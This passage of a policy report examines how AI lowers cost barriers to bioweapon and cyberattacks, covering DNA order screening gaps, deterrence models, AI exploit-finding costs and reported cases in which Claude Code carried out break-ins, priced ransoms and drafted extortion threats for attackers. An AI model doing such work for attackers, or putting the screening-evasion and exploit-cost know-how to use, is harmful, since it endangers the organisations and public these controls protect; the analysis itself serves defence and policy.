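As the critics say, doubling a few trained people's chances of success does more damage than improving beginners' chances tenfold. The opposite is true if easier work also draws in many more beginners. The best reply to the critics is therefore that the old barrier kept a very large number of people from trying at all, and that even a small change in their chances could matter. Nobody knows how many of them would want to try, and a trial with paid volunteers cannot measure this.

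Trained people may also be easier to deter. They tend to have employers, colleagues who might notice something strange, and careers to lose, all of which raise q and F. But there are many of them, and they are not closely watched. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and many of those graduates no longer work in or near a laboratory.

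AI companies have found in tests that biologists with doctorates write better plans with AI than without it, but nobody appears to have published a trial of trained people doing the laboratory work. METR calls for researchers to start piloting such trials, which it says are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the goal is something new, and the work needs closer oversight. For now, the evidence is strongest for untrained people, who were the least likely to succeed anyway.

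Some deliberate controls can also work better on beginners than on trained people. A beginner has to ask an AI model for help at nearly every step, which gives the company that runs the model many chances to notice a dangerous project. A trained person may need help with only one or two steps, and those questions can look like ordinary research. Both still have to get the DNA from somewhere, so a supplier that checks its orders can stop either of them.

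## Tests of DNA order screening

In DNA order screening, a supplier of synthetic DNA checks who the customer is and whether the ordered sequence is dangerous. Companies began doing this in the early 2000s, as synthetic DNA was getting cheaper, so it is an early example of a deliberate control built while a cost barrier was falling. Researchers have tested it with real orders.

### What a supplier checks

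Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of toxin genes and genes from dangerous organisms. If it finds a match, the supplier has to decide whether the match matters and whether the customer has a good reason to order the DNA. The supplier cannot refuse every order that produces a match, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests often need genes from dangerous viruses.

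According to Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, recent national and international guidance agrees that suppliers should confirm every customer's identity but need to investigate background and purpose only when the sequence is worrying. Suppliers should also find out who will receive DNA sold through a reseller. This comes close to Surden's principle of least constraint, since someone who orders harmless DNA only has to prove who they are.

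### From rival standards to a consortium

In 2002 American scientists reported making poliovirus from purchased DNA, without starting from live virus. Congress responded to fears about this kind of synthesis in 2004 by making it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) explain in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that the law defined smallpox so broadly that it arguably included the harmless virus used in the vaccine. Suppliers worried that an ordinary order could involve them in a serious felony.

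In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a 78-letter piece of smallpox DNA, from a genome of about 185,000 letters, to show how few companies screened orders. Seven suppliers formed a consortium that summer, both to prevent misuse and to influence regulation before a disaster led to more laws like the one passed in 2004. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

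By 2009 suppliers disagreed about how much checking they could afford. A group led by German companies drafted a code requiring human experts to examine the closest match to each order. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing the experts with software that would compare orders with a continually updated list of dangerous sequences. This method was faster and cheaper but less thorough, and after criticism the two companies withdrew the plan within months.

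In November 2009 those two companies and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Companies that chose to join rejected the cheaper standard and agreed to screen both customers and sequences, keep records and report suspicious orders.

In 2010, the US Department of Health and Human Services published its own guidance, which *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* calls the first from any national government. It recommended the same two checks but did not require them. Officials had preferred voluntary guidance partly because they could update it more easily than a law, but they did not revise it until 2023.

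### Why a supplier might not screen

The cost of human review was already a problem in 2009, and it has grown relative to the price of DNA. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites a study in which checking one customer by hand cost $14.04. The essay puts a typical gene order at $70 to $210, so the check adds 7% to 20% to the price. At $1 a base, roughly the price around 2010, the same order would have cost about ten times as much, and the check would have added only 0.7% to 2%.

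This exaggerates the burden for regular customers, because a supplier does not have to investigate them again for every order. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* gives a much lower estimate of £0.95 per order for checking that customers are legitimate, perhaps because few orders need a full investigation. But even a small cost matters if competitors can avoid it. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* adds that suppliers who screen may lose customers who want DNA quickly and with little review.

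Nearly all the benefit of screening goes to the public rather than the supplier. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so the danger seems remote, and if someone did, investigators might never learn who had sold the DNA. The consortium also has no way to punish companies outside it. A supplier that ignores it can still sell directly to anyone, whereas Joseph Breen could keep an unapproved film out of the best cinemas.

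AI has also begun to reduce the cost of screening. In the study that IFP cites, AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate as human checks and cost $1.18 per customer. That is 0.6% to 1.7% of a typical order, about the same share as a manual check in 2010. IFP expects the lower cost to persuade more suppliers to screen, but not those who see no benefit in it.

### What the audits found

In October 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested order screening at 38 DNA suppliers, and 36 shipped material they should have refused to ship.

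The result does not mean that 36 dangerous projects would have succeeded, since most beginners in the Active Site trial failed even when given DNA and a laboratory. It also gives equal weight to small and large suppliers, and it doesn't measure how many people the possibility of a check had already deterred. But screening exists to stop such orders, and only 5% of the suppliers refused them.

IFP mentions a 2025 study that also found many suppliers shipping potentially dangerous sequences, and says scientists "hotly debated" its methods. Staff at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote the IFP essay. They helped with one unpublished audit and saw evidence from two others, conducted in 2023 and 2024. They say the audits confirmed that screening across the industry was inadequate. The auditors kept the results private to avoid exposing particular weaknesses, which is sensible, but it means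 outsiders cannot tell whether suppliers were doing any better by 2024.

The evidence that the software has improved is better. A study in *Science* found that AI design tools from about 2023 could alter dangerous proteins enough that screening programs missed them, and developers then updated the programs. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four updated programs. Without further changes, two reliably detected altered sequences as short as 50 letters, and the other two improved after another upgrade.

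Better software helps only if suppliers use it and act on its warnings. For this reason, IFP thought in June 2026 that evasion by AI was a less urgent problem than suppliers who did not screen at all. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, who wrote that assessment, were more worried by November. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), they write that because of AI agents, many screening procedures may be inadequate without further updates, and they no longer consider it enough to screen only orders for whole genes.

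No one appears to have published a repeat of the MIT audit. The screening programs have improved against the threat Horvitz tested, but nobody outside the industry can say whether more suppliers now refuse a dangerous order.

### American rules

In April 2024 the White House announced that anyone with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the rule was due to cover sequences of 200 letters or more from 26 April 2025 and to extend to 50 letters in October 2026. Suppliers vouched for their own screening, and IFP reports that independent tests later found some of them screened badly.

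On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months after that deadline, and will come fully into force in October 2027.

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the main changes. Suppliers to federally funded researchers must put every order of 50 letters or more through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers and screening services itself instead of relying only on suppliers' own assurances.

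Reporting suspicious orders may matter as much as refusing them, because a buyer who is refused can keep trying. Under the new policy, screening services report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. The authorities can then notice when several suppliers have refused the same person, so each failed attempt raises that person's chance of getting caught.

The penalties fall mostly on buyers. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. Nobody expects these researchers to start a pandemic, but the policy is supposed to work indirectly, by giving suppliers a commercial reason to screen. This can work. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted better software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

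A supplier with no federally funded customers has no such reason. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens does not use federal money, and the policy does not cover private companies or individuals who buy DNA for themselves. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes the bioengineer Drew Endy, who calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly. A later president could also change the policy without Congress's approval.

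The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 (S. 3741) would close much of this gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill in January 2026. It would cover everyone who sells synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to people in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and must also set up audits, including surprise test orders. Courts could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company.

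Whether such a penalty would be enough to deter a company from skipping checks depends on what the checks cost. Checking 10,000 customers a year by hand would cost $140,400, so skipping the checks saves money on average unless the company has at least a 19% chance each year of having to pay the full $750,000. AI-assisted checks would cost $11,800, which lowers that threshold to 1.6%. Cheaper checks therefore make the law much easier to enforce, even if the number of audits stays the same.

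Neither S. 3741 nor a similar bill in the House had become law by mid-November 2026, and NTI was already hoping for action in the next Congress. Political support is unusually broad. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American DNA manufacturers are among the signatories of *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which helped organise it. The manufacturers would benefit from a law because it would impose the same costs on competitors who don't screen. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, support mandatory screening but warn that large companies can meet complicated rules more easily than small ones. To limit the burden, the bill exempts clearly harmless products from customer checks and allows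 faster review for universities.

### Europe and Britain

The European Commission proposed a broader rule in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The rule would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen orders. National authorities would audit suppliers, and fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. The Act is not yet law, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to pass in 2027.

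Britain published guidance in October 2024 that asks suppliers to check sequences and customers. It is voluntary, and unlike the American framework, it does not make research funding depend on compliance. IFP says that the government has since made mandatory screening a priority. IFP also cites an estimate by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe that Britain would gain £3.50 for each £1 spent on mandatory screening, mainly by avoiding pandemic damage. Any such estimate depends on how likely a deliberate pandemic is and how much screening would reduce that risk, and nobody can measure either.

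### Whether 80% of suppliers would be enough

IFP argues that these rules can work even if some suppliers are careless. It says screening would reduce the risk substantially if about 80% of suppliers did it and 90% of suppliers could recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. IFP worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande to model a would-be attacker who may be deterred at the start, find a supplier that does not screen, or be refused and then either try again or be arrested. In the model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% achieved almost nothing, while gains came quickly above 50% or 60%.

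A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose the attacker chooses suppliers at random, and a supplier that screens catches the order nine times in ten. After each refusal, the attacker is equally likely to try again or to stop, whether from fear or because the police intervene.

| Suppliers that screen | Chance of success on the first try | Chance of success in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 90% |
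| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

Going from 20% to 50% coverage reduces the attacker's eventual chance of success by 19 percentage points, and going from 50% to 80% reduces it by another 27. This supports IFP's view that patchy screening does little. But going from 80% to 100% reduces it by a further 26 points with a smaller increase in coverage, so there is no reason here to stop at 80%. IFP calls 80% a target and says that nothing special happens at that level.

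A 44% chance of success would also be alarming if every attacker were capable of causing a pandemic. IFP argues that screening would deter many people from ever placing a first order. That is plausible, but deterrence is the part of the model with the least evidence, since nobody knows how many people have considered such an order and decided against it. If attackers never gave up and the police never caught them, they would all eventually succeed at any level of coverage in the table.

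The calculation also assumes that attackers can't tell which suppliers screen. If they can, they will go to one that doesn't, and 80% coverage will achieve little more than 20%. IFP accepts that this displacement would defeat the system. It proposes keeping attackers uncertain about which suppliers screen, and compares screening to LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden in cars so that police could find stolen ones. IFP says that car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it.

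The comparison is helpful but makes DNA screening look better than it is. A professional car thief steals many cars, so even a small risk per theft adds up, whereas someone planning a biological attack may need only a few successful orders. Thieves also can't tell from the outside whether a car has a hidden transmitter, while a DNA company's customers, employees and reputation can reveal how it treats orders.

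For the same reason, IFP warned against publishing lists of suppliers that screen. However, under the new American policy, the government will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. The policy would be hard to run without a list, because researchers need to know where they may buy. An unlisted supplier may still screen, so some uncertainty remains about which suppliers don't. But requiring every supplier to screen, as in S. 3741, would preserve more uncertainty, because a company that broke the rule would have a strong reason to hide it.

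Geography makes 80% coverage harder to reach. By IFP's count, 25% of the roughly 200 companies that sell gene-length DNA are in the United States, 11% are in the European Union and 33% are in China. If every American and European supplier screened and nobody else did, coverage would be only 36%. China has no national screening rules, although some of its largest suppliers belong to the consortium and say they screen.

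The rules may reach further than this count suggests. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. They think its rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell there. The effect is greatest if companies screen all customers the same way. A company that screened only its American orders would still comply with S. 3741, which covers sales to people in the United States. NTI wants Congress to cover sales to foreign customers too.

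### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

Benchtop synthesisers could weaken order screening because they make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, without a supplier seeing the order. There are few of these machines today, but IFP expects them to become more common and to produce longer sequences.

The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. The new policy also regulates their use, by requiring each new machine to run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work. This is an explicit structural constraint in Surden's sense, like the computer that limits a car's speed. The 1662 Licensing Act similarly required builders of printing presses to notify the Stationers, but the government can now build the restriction into the machine itself.

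The policy does not apply to machines that laboratories already own. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes, points out that it encourages but does not require manufacturers to replace or buy back older machines. Each unrestricted machine sold before the rules take effect may remain in use for years, so delay does more harm here than with mail-order DNA, where a supplier can begin screening at any time. Monrad and colleagues say they know of no one who works full-time on securing these machines.

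People looking for a dangerous pathogen may also avoid synthetic DNA. IFP considers collections of live pathogens about as important to secure as the DNA supply, and Gronvall notes that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch. She supports screening but wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

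## Measurements of what a cyberattack costs

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Nearly every organisation runs software with vulnerabilities, and many people choose weak passwords, yet most internet users are not harmed in any given year. This is hard to explain if a computer is only as secure as its weakest point.

### Why attackers leave most weak targets alone

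Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research offered an answer in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). A criminal who attacks people by the million has to spend something on each of them, including the many who yield nothing. In simplified form, the attack pays only if

sv > c

where s is the share of targets on whom it succeeds, v is the average gain from a success and c is the average cost per target. The condition resembles the deterrence model, except that these attackers don't know in advance which targets are worth the trouble. They have to cover the cost of all the failures.

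One of their examples is a bank customer whose dog's name would open her account. Anyone who knows the name can rob her, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dog's name opens one account in 1,000 and that each of those accounts yields $1,000. A name is then worth $1 on average. If someone paid the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour takes 20 minutes to find each name, each one costs $2.42. An attack on a million people would lose $1.4 million, and that expected loss protects the 1,000 customers who are vulnerable.

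An AI agent that could find each name for 10 cents would turn that loss into a $900,000 profit. The agent that Lermen and colleagues used to unmask forum users cost $1 to $4 a person. That would have been too expensive for this attack, but at the rate AI prices are falling, it would not stay too expensive for long.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, adds that criminals need either costs that stay low as the number of targets grows or an efficient way to pick out the profitable ones. When profitable targets become ten times rarer, an attacker's return generally falls more than tenfold. AI could therefore help criminals by making attacks cheaper and by sorting targets by likely profit beforehand. Herley's argument is about crime for profit, and a government that wants the files of one particular ministry does not need the average target to be profitable.

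Roitzsch (2010), in *Plight of the Targeted Attacker*, notes that a real spam campaign earned about $2,800 from 350 million emails, so the spammers could spend at most $0.000008 per email without losing money. The same amount would cover only 386 targets if each took an hour of minimum-wage labour. Adding personal details to the emails might have raised the response 4.5-fold, but would have been profitable only if it cost less than about $0.00002 per email.

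In 2026, even very cheap AI would have exceeded that limit. Roodman and Bye put the cost of answering one science question at $0.0004, which is 20 times the limit. Writing an email is a different task, but the comparison suggests that the least profitable spam earns too little to cover much use of AI. A fraud that earns hundreds of dollars from each victim can easily cover the cost.

### The unused passwords in the Uber breach

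*The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes two criminals who hired a programmer in 2016 to write a script that tested leaked passwords. The script found more than 100,000 that still worked and gave access to private code repositories. The pair ranked the affected organisations by website popularity and started with Uber, which was at the top. They used only one other set of passwords before police arrested them, leaving more than 99.99% unused.

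The script made testing passwords almost effortless, but a person still had to look through the code, find valuable data and negotiate with the company to make money from each one. The criminals ranked the list by website traffic to decide where to spend their time, which was a crude form of the sorting that Herley describes. Companies lower on the list benefited because the criminals' time was limited.

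The percentage is hard to interpret because the arrests cut the criminals' work short and many of the passwords probably opened nothing of value. Nobody can say how far down the list the criminals would have gone, but it is hard to imagine two people working through even 1,000 organisations by hand.

### What a flaw costs to buy

Brokers buy software flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and resell them, mostly to governments. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone and up to $3 million for a way to break into the Chrome browser. In 2019 its highest offer for any phone was $3 million. The usual explanation is that phone makers improved their security, which would mean they raised this cost barrier on purpose.

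These are advertised prices, and the actual sales are secret. They also cover much more than one flaw, because a broker wants a complete, reliable exploit, which often combines several flaws, and the seller has to keep quiet about it afterwards. At the other extreme, the curl project's rewards averaged about $1,150 a flaw. Crowdfense published its list before AI systems became good at this work, so the list can't show whether AI has lowered prices.

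### What AI systems spend

The most complete accounts of AI spending come from developers and from a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In December 2025, Anthropic published an account of a test on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. In its test, OpenAI's GPT-5 examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, at a cost of $3,476. It found two it could exploit and took $3,694 from them in a simulation.

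Examining each contract cost $1.22 and brought in $1.30 on average, so the attack met Florêncio and Herley's condition by 8 cents. It would have lost money if it had found only one of the two flaws. If the cost of examining a contract fell 13-fold in a year, as Roodman and Bye's trend would imply, the same two flaws would yield a profit of more than $1.20 per contract examined. However, rivals would be searching the same contracts by then, and owners could afford to check them too.

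| Task | Spending on AI | Result | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking new smart contracts (GPT-5, 2025) | $3,476 | Two flaws, both exploited in simulation | Researchers' time, building the test system |
| Finding flaws in the OpenBSD operating system (Claude Mythos Preview, 2026) | Under $20,000 | Several dozen flaws | Checking the findings, turning them into exploits |
| Exploiting Firefox flaws it had already found (Claude Opus 4.6, 2026) | About $4,000 | Two exploits | Finding the flaws, getting past protections that testers had removed |
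| Finding and fixing flaws in DARPA's contest (seven teams' systems, 2025) | About $152 a task | 54 of 63 planted flaws found | Two years of development by expert teams |

Cost estimates depend heavily on whether they include failed attempts. In the OpenBSD search, the run that found the most serious flaw, which had gone unnoticed for 27 years, cost less than $50. But Anthropic made about 1,000 runs, and nobody could have known beforehand which one would succeed, so $50 understates the cost of finding the flaw. The Firefox total includes several hundred failed attempts, so each working exploit cost about $2,000.

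All four figures leave out the cost of the experts who set up the systems and decided what counted as a success. They also leave out the later steps of a real attack. A criminal has to find an organisation that uses the flawed software, get in, avoid notice and turn the access into money, and may need to rent untraceable servers. If those steps stay expensive, the total cost of an attack falls by a much smaller percentage than the cost of exploits does.

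Sanabria reports one set of figures for attacks by real criminals. Researchers at the consulting firm NorForge obtained the figures because the criminals had left their control panels open to the internet. The criminals evidently knew little about hacking. They gave an AI agent instructions as vague as a request to fetch credit cards, and the agent sometimes succeeded. The attacks cost $4.17 per target, and roughly one in twelve worked, so each success cost about $50.

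At that price, trying the next 1,000 organisations on the Uber criminals' list would cost $4,170, which two people could easily afford. The comparison is loose, because the criminals NorForge observed mostly got into systems with very basic mistakes and did not start with working passwords. NorForge could observe only criminals careless enough to expose themselves, and more competent ones may pay less per success. Sanabria notes that models running on the attackers' own computers would have been cheaper. The $50 leaves out the criminals' time. Florêncio and Herley's condition also depends on what the average break-in earned, and there is no estimate of that.

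### How skilled Claude Mythos Preview is

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to selected organisations because of its ability to find and exploit flaws. When Anthropic repeated the Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence two months later. It combined about 15 benchmarks into an index and drew a trend line through models released since early 2025. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can build exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

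Being seven months ahead means reaching a level in April that the trend would have reached around November. This gives defenders less time to prepare for falling cost barriers but doesn't change where the trend leads. The result is also specific to exploitation. Two of the tests behind the jump gave models a description of a real flaw and asked them to exploit it, and one of those tests ran with standard security protections switched off.

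Epoch AI was much less certain that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so these organisations may have found more because they searched more. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a whole program, so this doesn't establish that small models could have found those flaws themselves.

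Stenberg's curl was a harder test, because other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and Stenberg saw no evidence that it was better than its predecessors. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. Such an advantage still lowers costs, because people have to check what a model reports. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that several leading models together had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

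*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed one of these, a 32-step takeover of a corporate network, in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI adds that a later version also took over a second simulated network, which no other model had done, in three of ten attempts.

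A commenter on the forum Hacker News, in a thread under dgavey's *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, roughly guessed that a full takeover costs around $10,000. It is unclear whether that includes failed attempts. The comment also quotes two of the institute's caveats, that nobody was defending the simulated network and that the scores did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. For these reasons, Quinn reports for the technology site Digit, the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

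### AI in real attacks

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one person had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code helped with the break-ins, read the stolen financial records to suggest how much each victim could pay, and drafted the threats. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

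Reading through stolen files was the kind of labour that had protected most of the organisations on the Uber criminals' list. An extortionist would once have needed accomplices or a lot of time to do it for 17 victims in about a month. With demands this large, even $10,000 per attack would be a minor expense. The case shows that one person could run such a campaign, but not how profitable it was, because Anthropic did not report how many victims paid.

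In its second report, in November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it believed was working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each campaign. Some of the passwords the model returned did not work, and some of the information it labelled secret was public, so the attackers had to check its results.

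States could always afford to attack their most important targets, but AI may have enabled the same staff to handle more of the lesser ones. Espionage would then extend to organisations that were previously too unimportant to target, much as cheap GPS trackers let the FBI follow suspects who did not justify a team of agents.

Both reports come from Anthropic, whose models the attackers misused. Anthropic can see how its customers use its models, which outsiders cannot, but it cannot see attackers who use other models, and it chose which cases to publish. Some security researchers complained that the November report lacked the technical details needed to confirm it. Neither report compares the attackers with similar people working without AI, so the 80–90% figure is a share of the work and doesn't measure uplift.

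*AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a less dramatic change. It summarises a review of incidents by ReliaQuest, which sells security services. The review found that criminals were using AI to write convincing messages, build fake login pages and produce malicious programs faster, but their basic methods of breaking in stayed the same. This fits an explanation based on cost, because an old method can do much more damage once it becomes worth using on smaller targets.

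### Twice as many flaws, and the share that attackers use

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 13 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published that year. Another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws. VulnCheck also reports that attackers had exploited 1,363 flaws, about 1.4% of the number published, and describes that share as stable.

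If the share of flaws that are exploited stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. At exactly 1.4%, the 2025 total would mean about 670 exploited flaws and the 2026 total about 1,400. A hospital's security staff would have 730 more exploited flaws to worry about, and the roughly 50,000 additional flaws that nobody used would not help them.

The share has fallen. VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) counted 884 exploited flaws in 2025, or 1.8% of the number published. The share therefore fell by about a quarter while the number of exploited flaws rose by 54%, with almost seven weeks of 2026 left. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026), also from VulnCheck, shows the share falling from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026.

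Security researchers at Cisco and Google also found this pattern. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports Cisco's figures, which are based on the US government's list of exploited flaws. *Google* (Greig, 2026) reports Google's figures.

| Who counted | Change in published flaws | Change in exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | More than doubled from 2025 to mid-November 2026 | From 884 to 1,363, up 54% |
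| Cisco | Up 105% in a year | Up 37% |
| Google | Monthly total doubled between January and August 2026 | 127 in all of 2025, 141 in the first eight months of 2026 |

Google's figures work out to a 67% rise in the monthly rate of exploitation. The organisations report different increases because they require different evidence that someone has exploited a flaw, but they all found that exploitation rose much less than publication. The gap is clearest in Microsoft's figures. Hinton reports that the company published 975 flaws in its September update and 1,415 in October's, after averaging about 100 a month before June. Attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws and one of October's.

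Florêncio and Herley's argument helps to explain this. If attackers already had more weak targets than they could profitably attack, a larger supply of flaws would change their behaviour little. A fall in the labour needed for each target would matter more, but counts of flaws are a poor way to detect it. An exploited flaw counts once whether attackers used it against one company or 100,000. Attacks that use a stolen password, as at Uber, or an organisation's own mistakes in setting up its website may not involve a published flaw. AI could make such attacks far more common without changing the 1.4%.

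The percentage also has technical problems. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks both counts, does not divide one by the other, partly because more organisations can now register flaws, which increases the number published without any change in the software. The flaws that attackers exploit in a given year may also be several years old. CyberScoop reports a narrower VulnCheck figure that avoids mixing years by counting only flaws published in 2025, of which attackers exploited 422, or 1%. That figure will rise as attackers exploit more of those flaws, as will the figure for the thousands of flaws published in autumn 2026.

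### Who benefits from flaws that AI finds

Garrity identified 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. By November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) had credited Anthropic with finding 442 flaws, of which attackers had exploited two. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, they would have exploited about six, but many of the flaws were new, and the difference could be chance.

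VulnCheck treats these results as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. They are good evidence that flaws found with AI and then reported are no more attractive to attackers than other flaws, but they provide little evidence about flaws that attackers find with AI, because attackers don't disclose how they found them.

Garrity's data allow an indirect check on whether AI has made it cheap for attackers to discover new flaws. If it had, more flaws should have been attacked on or before the day they were published. In 2025, 29% of the 884 exploited flaws were attacked that early, an average of about 128 per half-year. In the first half of 2026, 23% of 495 were, or about 116. These figures show no surge through June, although they would not include flaws that attackers have kept secret.

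Google's researchers suggest that attackers may find it easier to start from flaws that others have published. AI can compare a program's code before and after a patch to locate the flaw that was fixed. This would save attackers the cost of finding flaws themselves, and they could use each reported flaw until users installed the patch.

There is some evidence that attackers now move faster. Garrity found that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much the same as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025, so the fall in the median does not reflect an increase in very early attacks.

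*OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes the attacks that followed when VulnCheck and others published more than 100 flaws in a free medical-records program in November 2026. Attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over the next 23 days, decoy copies of the program that VulnCheck had set up in seven countries recorded more than 1,000 attacks from only 12 internet addresses.

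## Restricted access and faster repair in cybersecurity

For most of the internet's history, few people had the skill to find and exploit unknown software flaws, so nobody had to decide who should be able to. In 2026 AI companies began deciding who could use their models to do this, and the US government soon became involved. Most of their controls are meant to keep this ability from attackers. Repairing software instead makes attacks less likely to succeed, whatever tools the attackers have.

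### Choosing who gets the strongest models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without putting it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model was available for defensive work to 11 partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, so it restricted access to give the people who fix software a head start.

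Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that other organisations spent two months lobbying for access. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, who each had to meet the company's security requirements.

OpenAI vetted people more widely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI introduced automated identity checks for individuals in February, while organisations applied for their teams. It later offered GPT-5.5 at three levels of access. As OpenAI describes them, anyone could use the ordinary version to review code and write patches, and verified defenders could also analyse malicious programs and check reported flaws. A third version, for writing exploits and carrying out authorised test break-ins, required stronger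 verification.

In October Anthropic adopted a similar system, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out in detail.

| Level | Who can apply | Work it allows | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious programs, checking reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations with professional testers | Authorised test break-ins, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
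| Specialized | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids | The riskiest authorised tests | 25 | None, because the US government takes part in each review |

An individual must show a government photo ID. A small testing firm that lacks the usual accreditations must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide recent evidence of work for a client. All three levels forbid extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working) and physical damage.

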